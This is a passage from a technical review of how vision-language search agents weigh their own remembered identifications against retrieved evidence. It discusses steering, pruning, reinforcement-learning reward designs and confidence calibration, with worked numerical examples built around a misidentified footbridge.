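The tools also made some right answers wrong. *ToolSmith* attributes these losses partly to image searches that returned a similar but wrong subject. In other cases, the agent found the right result with a basic tool, then trusted a generated tool that contradicted it. The paper doesn't count either kind of loss, so the net gains could hide many cases where a lookalike replaced a correct identification.

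A footbridge would be especially vulnerable to this. If the image search wrongly returns B, the tool can look up B's opening year and give the agent an answer that is sourced and consistent but wrong. Running the image search first makes an agent less likely to keep an untested wrong guess, but it can also make the agent more likely to abandon a correct one.

The agent could compare the user's photograph with the pictures it finds before accepting a name, but this comparison isn't fully reliable either. In *Seeing What Is Actually There* (2026), models received an altered picture with the original. This often helped them notice changes that were easy to compare, such as a different number of objects. But some models improved only slightly, and others relied even more on what they expected to see.

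### Pushing the network towards one source

Researchers can also intervene inside the network. The back-patching experiments did this, and made models follow false passages about pictures more often. In *Seeing or Knowing?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) looked for a single direction in a model's internal numbers that controls whether it answers from the picture or from memory.

One study tested whether models can switch sources when instructed, using WhatIfVis, its own collection of pictures that contradict common knowledge. Each model answered every question twice, once with an instruction to consider only the image and once with an instruction to ignore it. It got credit only if it favoured the right answer under both instructions. Six models with up to 9 billion parameters averaged 14.7%, so they rarely switched successfully.

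The researchers fine-tuned copies of the models to follow both instructions and used the copies to find the layers where the choice between picture and memory takes shape. They then learned a direction u, a list of numbers with a total length of 1. To steer the original model, they changed the final token's residual stream h as follows:

new h = h − (u · h)u + cu

The middle term removes h's component along the direction u, and the last term replaces it with a constant c. One value of c pushes the model towards the picture, and another pushes it towards memory. Replacing written instructions with these constants raised the average score from 14.7% to 37.7%. A random direction lowered the score to 5.9%. Fine-tuning scored higher than steering, at 52.7%.

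Steering adds very little computation at inference and leaves the model's weights unchanged. But it requires access to the model's internals, and finding the layers and the direction takes separate training. Someone also has to choose the value of c, and in the footbridge case nobody knows in advance whether memory deserves more trust. Steering towards memory would favour the remembered name whether it was right or wrong. The experiment didn't include retrieved documents, so it provides no setting for increasing trust in search results.

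*Enhancing Retrieval-Augmented Large Vision Language Models via Knowledge Conflict Mitigation* (An, Nie and colleagues, 2026) presents KCM, a training-free framework that weakens the model's memory. It prunes neurons that hold stored facts, so that those facts compete less with the retrieved documents. *PIP-KAG* (2025) takes a similar approach in text-only models, on the grounds that stored knowledge still influences answers even when other methods improve the use of documents. *Boosting Knowledge Utilization in Multimodal Large Language Models* attributes poor use of documents partly to how models distribute their attention, and adjusts both the attention and the output probabilities.

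Weakening a model's memory should make it less likely to keep a wrong answer when the retrieved document is right, but also less able to reject the document when it is wrong. For example, a model that has stored the fact that bridge A crosses a canal can reject a caption that places the bridge over a river. If pruning removed that fact along with any mistaken ones, the model would lose a good reason to reject the caption.

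The effects of such interventions may not carry over from one kind of conflict to another. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) describes earlier work on language models which found that attention heads favouring memory and heads favouring context could switch roles when the degree of conflict changed slightly. The heads that Ortu and colleagues used to steer answers about a howling wolf might therefore behave differently when the question is about a bridge. If models are easiest to push towards a source they already prefer, as Tang and colleagues found, a model that strongly favours its own wrong identification could be the hardest to correct.

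### Why a fixed push isn't calibration

Suppose a developer decides that a model gives too much weight to its own identifications, and subtracts 1.5 from the log-odds of the model's own answer whenever it conflicts with the search results. In the earlier footbridge calculation, the search results lowered the model's confidence in A from 90% to 75%, or log-odds of 1.1. The subtraction lowers the log-odds to −0.4, or a probability of 40%, so the model answers B.

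If the picture shows a famous landmark, the model's original 90% confidence in A may be accurate, and it should have kept A. If the picture shows a village footbridge, the model may be so overconfident that A is only 33% likely, and switching to B is correct. The model's log-odds are the same in both cases, so no single constant can produce the right decision in both.

Calibration would lower the model's confidence on footbridges but not on landmarks. The model would also have to weigh each search result by its reliability and avoid counting copied captions as independent evidence. Adding a constant to the model's log-odds makes none of these adjustments, so it could correct the model only if the log-odds were always wrong by the same amount.

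*Task Matters* (2025) reports a similar problem in text-only language models. Repeating the context to make a model rely on it more can help with some tasks, but it does harm when the model's stored knowledge should take priority.

An intervention could instead act only in certain cases. *Looks the Same, Answers Differently* (2026) tries this for a different problem, in which answers change when an image is altered, for example by blurring. At each step, the gap between the model's two most probable next tokens determines whether the method steers the model. But in the footbridge case, the gap would be large whether the model was confidently right or confidently wrong.

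Lai and Huang tested a simple method for choosing between S2VA and an ordinary prompt for each question. It reached an average accuracy of 71.3% across five models, below the 75.3% from always using S2VA. Choosing the better option for every question would have reached 82.2%, but their method couldn't reliably identify which option that was.

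## Can models be trained to know when to search and how far to trust the result?

Developers who can retrain a model could teach it when to search instead of relying on its memory, and how much weight to give the results. These are separate skills. A model might learn to search whenever it sees a village footbridge, but still accept whichever lookalike the search engine ranks highest.

Most recent work uses reinforcement learning. The model makes several attempts at each question, a formula gives each attempt a reward, and training makes attempts with rewards above the group's average more likely.

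### What a search cost teaches

Suppose a right answer earns 1, a wrong answer earns 0, and searching costs 0.1. If the model is right with probability p from memory and with probability q after a search, its expected rewards are:

without a search: p

with a search: q − 0.1

Searching increases the expected reward only if it raises the chance of a right answer by more than 10 percentage points. A model that names footbridges correctly 60% of the time should search if searching would raise that to more than 70%. Training with this reward therefore teaches the model to search when shown the kinds of picture it recognises poorly.

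If a correct answer gets a reward of 1 without a search and 0.9 with one, a model that guesses right 90% of the time gets the same average reward from guessing as from a perfect search. If it guesses right 95% of the time, guessing gets the higher reward. Training would then discourage the model from checking its guess, although a perfect search would correct every remaining mistake. Skipping the search may be sensible over thousands of questions, but a user whose bridge the model misidentifies gets a confident wrong name.

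Once the model has searched, the 0.1 penalty applies whichever answer it gives. The rest of the reward depends on whether it chooses correctly between its own guess and the search results. This encourages good judgement, but how strongly depends on the training questions. Suppose there are 100 conflicts in which either the guess or the results are right. If the results are right in 95 of them, a model that always adopts them earns 95 − 10 = 85, while one with perfect judgement earns 100 − 10 = 90, so good judgement adds little. If the results are right in only 60, always adopting them earns 50, while perfect judgement still earns 90. Training a model to weigh evidence therefore requires questions on which its memory and the search results are each often wrong.

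### MMSearch-R1

Wu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *MMSearch-R1*, trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B with a reward of this kind. The agent could make two searches per question. An image search returned up to five thumbnails with page titles, and a text search returned summaries of up to five pages. The reward was:

reward = 0.9 × accuracy × search factor + 0.1 × format

Accuracy is 1 if the answer exactly matches the reference, and format is 1 if the output follows the required layout. The search factor is 1 if the model doesn't search. When Yan, Wang and colleagues (2026) reproduced this reward in *ProMMSearchAgent*, they set the factor to 0.9 for answers that involved a search. A right answer then earns 1 from memory and 0.91 after searching.

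The training set had about 3,400 questions that required a search and 1,600 that didn't. To sort them, Wu and colleagues had a preliminary version of the agent attempt each question eight times. They labelled a question "search-free" if the agent was right at least once without searching, and "search-required" if it was right only when it searched. They discarded questions that the agent got wrong all eight times.

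This gives the agent practice at deciding when to search, but less practice at weighing the results. On every search-required question, a search had led to the right answer at least once and memory alone never had. If memory and the results disagree on such a question, trusting the results is usually the better choice.

On FVQA-test, a set of 1,800 questions about pictures, Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 20.3% correctly from memory and 52.9% when a fixed procedure made it search every time. *SimpleSearch-VL* lists the trained agent at 58.4%. Wu and colleagues report that, across five benchmarks, the agent matched a 32-billion-parameter model that always searched, with over 30% fewer searches.

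*Eliciting Self-Verification in Multimodal Reasoning Agents with Reinforcement Learning* (Sathish, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) examines the agent's mistakes on 2,000 questions. The agent failed to make a necessary search in over 10% of cases and searched unnecessarily in over 30%. Even when it wrote a good query and retrieved relevant evidence, it answered wrongly more than 28% of the time, and better decisions about when to search couldn't have prevented those errors.

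Searching can also make a model less accurate. Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing the Floor and Raising the Ceiling*, retrained MMSearch-R1 and found that it did worse on the SimpleVQA benchmark than the original model answering from memory. But in Wu and colleagues' tests, searching every time raised the same base model's SimpleVQA score from 38.4% to 51.6%. The two groups used different search tools, and Wang and colleagues also scored answers more strictly, so the benefit of searching seems to depend heavily on the set-up.

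### Learning what the model doesn't know

*SAKE* (Tang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) first teaches a model to recognise gaps in its knowledge, then uses reinforcement learning to refine its decisions about searching. Given a social media post with a picture, the model has to find the names in the text, say what type of thing each name refers to, and mark that thing in the picture if it appears there. This is easier than naming a footbridge in one respect, because the post already contains the name.

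When researchers asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B how sure it was, it reported high certainty for most entities, yet its answers without searching were wrong in 63.5% of samples. They therefore tested its accuracy by having it attempt each item four times. They labeled an item "no search" if all four attempts were right and "search" if all four were wrong, and kept the rest for reinforcement learning. Because these labels depend on accuracy rather than confidence, an entity that the model confidently misnames every time still gets the "search" label.

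A larger model then wrote 2,764 worked examples that followed the labels, including remarks such as "I am not sure, I need to search". After training on these, the model went through reinforcement learning with this reward:

reward = weighted F1 + weighted format score − weighted number of searches per entity

F1 combines the share of entities the model found with the share of its answers that were right. The penalty for searching applied only when F1 reached a set threshold, so the model could search freely on posts it was still getting wrong.

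The resulting agent searched 68.8% of the time on average and scored 75.6 and 63.5 on two benchmarks. The best earlier system, which always searched, scored 71.9 and 60.5. The table shows the results on the first benchmark when Tang and colleagues left out parts of the training.

| Training | F1 | Search rate |
|---|---|---|
| Full method | 75.6 | 66% |
| No search cost | 75.9 | 83% |
| Worked examples without the search labels | 69.9 | 0% |
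| No worked examples | 64.3 | 0% |
| No reinforcement learning | 61.9 | 87% |

Penalizing searches eliminated many of them with almost no loss of accuracy. The agent also learned to search more often for posts containing something new to it (72%) than for familiar ones (59%), though the difference is modest.

None of these comparisons isolates how well the agent judges search results. Tang and colleagues describe a misleading search for "Mr Tuff" that returned a video game, although the post was about a person. They use this example to argue for searching less often, but an agent that could weigh evidence would have rejected the video game. They also removed worked examples in which retrieved evidence had led to a wrong answer. It makes sense not to teach a model to copy mistakes, but corrected versions would have given it practice at rejecting bad evidence.

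### Rewarding the decision to search

Yan and colleagues point out a contradiction in MMSearch-R1's reward. On a question that the model can't answer from memory, the agent has to search, but the reward penalises it for doing so. Their agent instead earns credit for making the right decision:

reward = 0.7 × accuracy + 0.2 × decision + 0.1 × format

Qwen2.5-VL-7B answered 6,549 questions built from news sites, eight times each and without tools. The decision score was 1 for using a tool if all eight answers were wrong, and 1 for answering directly if at least one was right. At least one answer was right for 34.5% of the questions.

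One right answer in eight is a low bar. On a question labelled as not needing a tool, the model loses 0.2 by searching, equivalent to 29 percentage points of accuracy (0.2 ÷ 0.7). If it names a footbridge correctly 60% of the time, a search would have to raise that to at least 89% to be worthwhile. This favours the model's own guess much more strongly than MMSearch-R1 does, but only on some questions.

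In the same test set-up, the agent got 63.1% right on FVQA-test, compared with 58.0% for MMSearch-R1, and it also did better on the other four benchmarks. Yan and colleagues then trained versions on the same data with different rewards. The table shows each version's simple average across the five benchmarks.

| Reward | Accuracy | Questions with a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Full reward | 52.8% | 89% |
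| Larger share for the decision (0.3) | 49.5% | 89% |
| Credit for any tool call | 48.8% | 100% |
| Accuracy and format only | 52.6% | 100% |
| MMSearch-R1's search penalty | 47.7% | 82% |

The penalty made the agent search less and answer less accurately. Adding a reward for good decisions to the rewards for accuracy and format hardly improved accuracy. Its main benefit was about a tenth fewer tool calls. Giving the decision reward more weight lowered the score by three points, although Yan and colleagues describe the method as robust to the choice of weights.

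The decision score depends only on whether the agent used a tool. An agent that searches when it should and then copies a lookalike's name still earns 0.3. No version of the reward depended on whether the agent had checked the evidence.

Without guidance on when to search, Tang and colleagues' agent stopped searching entirely, while Yan and colleagues' agent searched every time, even though both started from Qwen2.5-VL-7B. They probably diverged because the untrained model already used tools on 84% of FVQA-test questions with Yan and colleagues' prompt but rarely used them with Tang and colleagues' prompt. Reinforcement learning can reward only what a model tries, so it may have amplified the behavior that was already common in each case.

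### Checking what the search returned

*SimpleSearch-VL* describes an agent trained to check evidence. Its image search returns a thumbnail with each page's title and address, and the agent learns to compare the thumbnail with the user's picture before trusting the title.

The researchers collected successful searches by a larger model, Qwen3-VL-235B. They used Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro to reject those with weak evidence and rewrite the reasoning in the rest to include the comparison, which left 5,193 worked examples. They then used reinforcement learning on about 2,000 more questions, giving 1 point for a right answer and 0.5 for the right format, with no penalty for searching. The reward doesn't measure verification, so the agent learns to verify from the worked examples and keeps doing it only if it leads to right answers.

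The 8-billion-parameter version's score rose from 65.3% to 76.8% on FVQA and by an average of 15.8 points across the benchmarks. The table isolates the effect of verification on average accuracy across four benchmarks. The researchers used samples of 100 questions for three of them.

| Agent | After worked examples | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| Original reasoning | 61.0% | 64.9% |
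| Reasoning with verification | 64.4% | 69.8% |
| Reasoning with verification, thumbnails removed at test time | 61.9% | 66.1% |

Verification seems to add three to five points, though some of that gain may come from other improvements Gemini made when it rewrote the reasoning. Removing the thumbnails gives a cleaner comparison because the trained model stays the same, and it lowered scores by 2.5 to 3.7 points. But a thumbnail can also help an agent identify the subject in the first place, so even this drop may not come entirely from losing verification.

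A thumbnail check would help with the footbridge if it showed a clear difference between A and B. It couldn't help in the Taylor Swift case, where the picture only illustrated songwriting in general. In another failure, the agent correctly identified the singer Dan Reeder and found the track lists of two albums, but misread them and named the wrong song as the one on both albums.

The worked examples also include only questions that Qwen3-VL-235B got wrong from memory, because the researchers removed every question it could answer directly. The examples show an agent how to reject a mismatched search result, but not how to keep a correct remembered answer when a convincing search result contradicts it.

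Sathish and colleagues directly reward their agent for judging evidence well. After each search, the agent marks every result as useful or not. During training, GPT-5 is given the right answer and marks the same results. The agent gets a higher reward when its marks match GPT-5's, but only if its final answer is also right. The reward also discourages searches on questions that the original model could answer, and encourages varied and useful queries.

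One agent, Qwen2.5-VL-7B trained on 5,000 questions from MMSearch-R1's dataset, got 65.3% of FVQA-test right, compared with 56.4% for an improved version of MMSearch-R1. Part of the gain came from deciding better when to search. The new agent answered 695 questions without searching, compared with 355 for the older agent, and each got about 79% of those right.

It also used evidence somewhat better, answering wrongly 29.1% of the time after a good query returned something useful, compared with 33.8% for the older agent. Adding the rewards for judging queries and results raised accuracy from 59.9% to 64.2%, but the study doesn't measure the two rewards' effects separately.

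The agent is still lenient. It rejected only 82 of the 2,933 results that GPT-5 rated useful (3%), but accepted 1,495 of the 2,557 that GPT-5 rated as noise (58%). It is therefore only about 1.7 times as likely to mark a useful result "useful" as it is to mark noise that way. Such a mark should change the odds that a result is useful very little, and it can't distinguish weak evidence from nearly conclusive evidence.

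### When the tool is a calculator

*When to Trust Tools?* (Xu, Ji and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct attempt to control how far a model trusts a result. It studies text-only models that solve mathematics problems and can write and run Python code. In 40% to 60% of failed cases, the model's reasoning conflicted with the code's output, and in over half of those conflicts the model followed its own reasoning.

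In one example, the model had to find the square of the shortest distance from the origin to a curve. Its code correctly gave 17, but its reasoning gave 18, and it answered 18. Ignoring a correct tool result accounted for at least 15% of the errors for every combination of model and benchmark in the analysis.

Their method, Adaptive Tool Trust Calibration, doesn't train the model. It pauses the model after a tool call and calculates a confidence score for the code:

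confidence = (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ)^(1/n)

Each p is the probability of the model's most likely token at one position in the code. If the score is at least 0.96, the method inserts a sentence telling the model to believe the output. Otherwise, it inserts one telling the model to consider improving the code or changing its reasoning. Across eight models, this raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 4.1 to 7.5 points.

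The threshold matters because both the reasoning and the code can be wrong. Accuracy fell when Xu and colleagues set it so low that the models always trusted the tool, and also when they set it too high. Any threshold from 0.93 to 0.98 worked well. They report only net gains, so it is unclear how often the method made a model abandon a right answer.

The score works for code because a Python interpreter almost always runs a program correctly, so a wrong output is usually caused by the program the model wrote. Xu and colleagues found that code confidence rose with the quality of the reasoning before the code, as judged by another model.

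This link does not hold for a search engine, which can return a false page even when the model's query is clear. In the footbridge case, a model that is wrongly sure the bridge is A could write "When did bridge A open?" with high confidence, and the high score would then lead it to trust pages about the wrong bridge. In a reverse image search, the query is the photograph, so the model may not write any query to score.

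Pausing after each result and choosing between "accept" and "reconsider" could still work for images. The score would have to measure the result itself, for example by checking how well the retrieved pictures match the user's photograph, whether they show a detail that distinguishes A from B, and whether the pages are independent. Developers would also need to set the threshold using real search errors. Xu and colleagues leave tests with search engines for future work.

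### Conflicts that either side can win

The image agents in these studies used real search results, so both their memory and the evidence they retrieved must sometimes have been wrong. But the main results don't show how often an agent kept a wrong name despite good evidence, or dropped a correct name because of bad evidence. Overall accuracy can rise when one of these errors becomes rarer, even if the other becomes more common.

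Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, ran a controlled test in which either a model's prior knowledge or new evidence could be right. They used only tiny, text-only models in a puzzle game. In the game, a key normally opens a chest but fails one time in five by chance. On 5% of the chests, the lock has changed and only a hammer works. The models learned these rates from nine million training games, so the researchers knew exactly how much the models should trust the key after each failure.

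By Bayes' rule, the probability that the lock has changed is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. If the player has only one more try, the hammer is the better choice once that probability passes 44%. The table shows how likely the average model was to choose the hammer before and after reinforcement learning that rewarded only success.

| Failures of the key | Probability that the lock has changed | Before | After |
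|---|---|---|---|
| One | 21% | 22% | 10% |
| Two | 57% | 56% | 77% |

The models became more likely to keep trying the key when they should and to switch when they should give up on it. So rewarding right answers can teach a model to weigh its expectations against evidence, if the training includes both kinds of case. But the models' probabilities no longer matched the real ones, because the training rewarded good choices and not accurate confidence.

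The training also failed when switching was too rare at the start. When the switch appeared in at most one of the 232 decisions that followed two failures in the early games, none of 90 training runs learned it, and the models became even less likely to try it. With four or eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned it. A VLM that almost never abandons a name it is confident in might likewise need worked examples of doing so before reinforcement learning could help.

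To reward accurate confidence as well, developers could have the model state a probability with its answer and subtract a penalty for the mismatch:

reward = accuracy − (stated confidence − accuracy)²

If a model identifies 60% of footbridges correctly, it averages a score of 0.27 when it states 90% confidence and 0.36 when it states 60%, so it scores higher when its stated confidence matches its accuracy. Xiao, Xu and Gan's VL-Calibration has the same goal but does not address conflicts with search results.

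To teach a model how far to trust a search, developers could apply this reward to the confidence it states after reading the results. The training set would have to include pictures the model names correctly and pictures it confidently misnames, each paired with both sound and misleading pages. If the misleading pages came from real searches for lookalikes, the model would train on the kind of errors that a search for the footbridge is likely to return.
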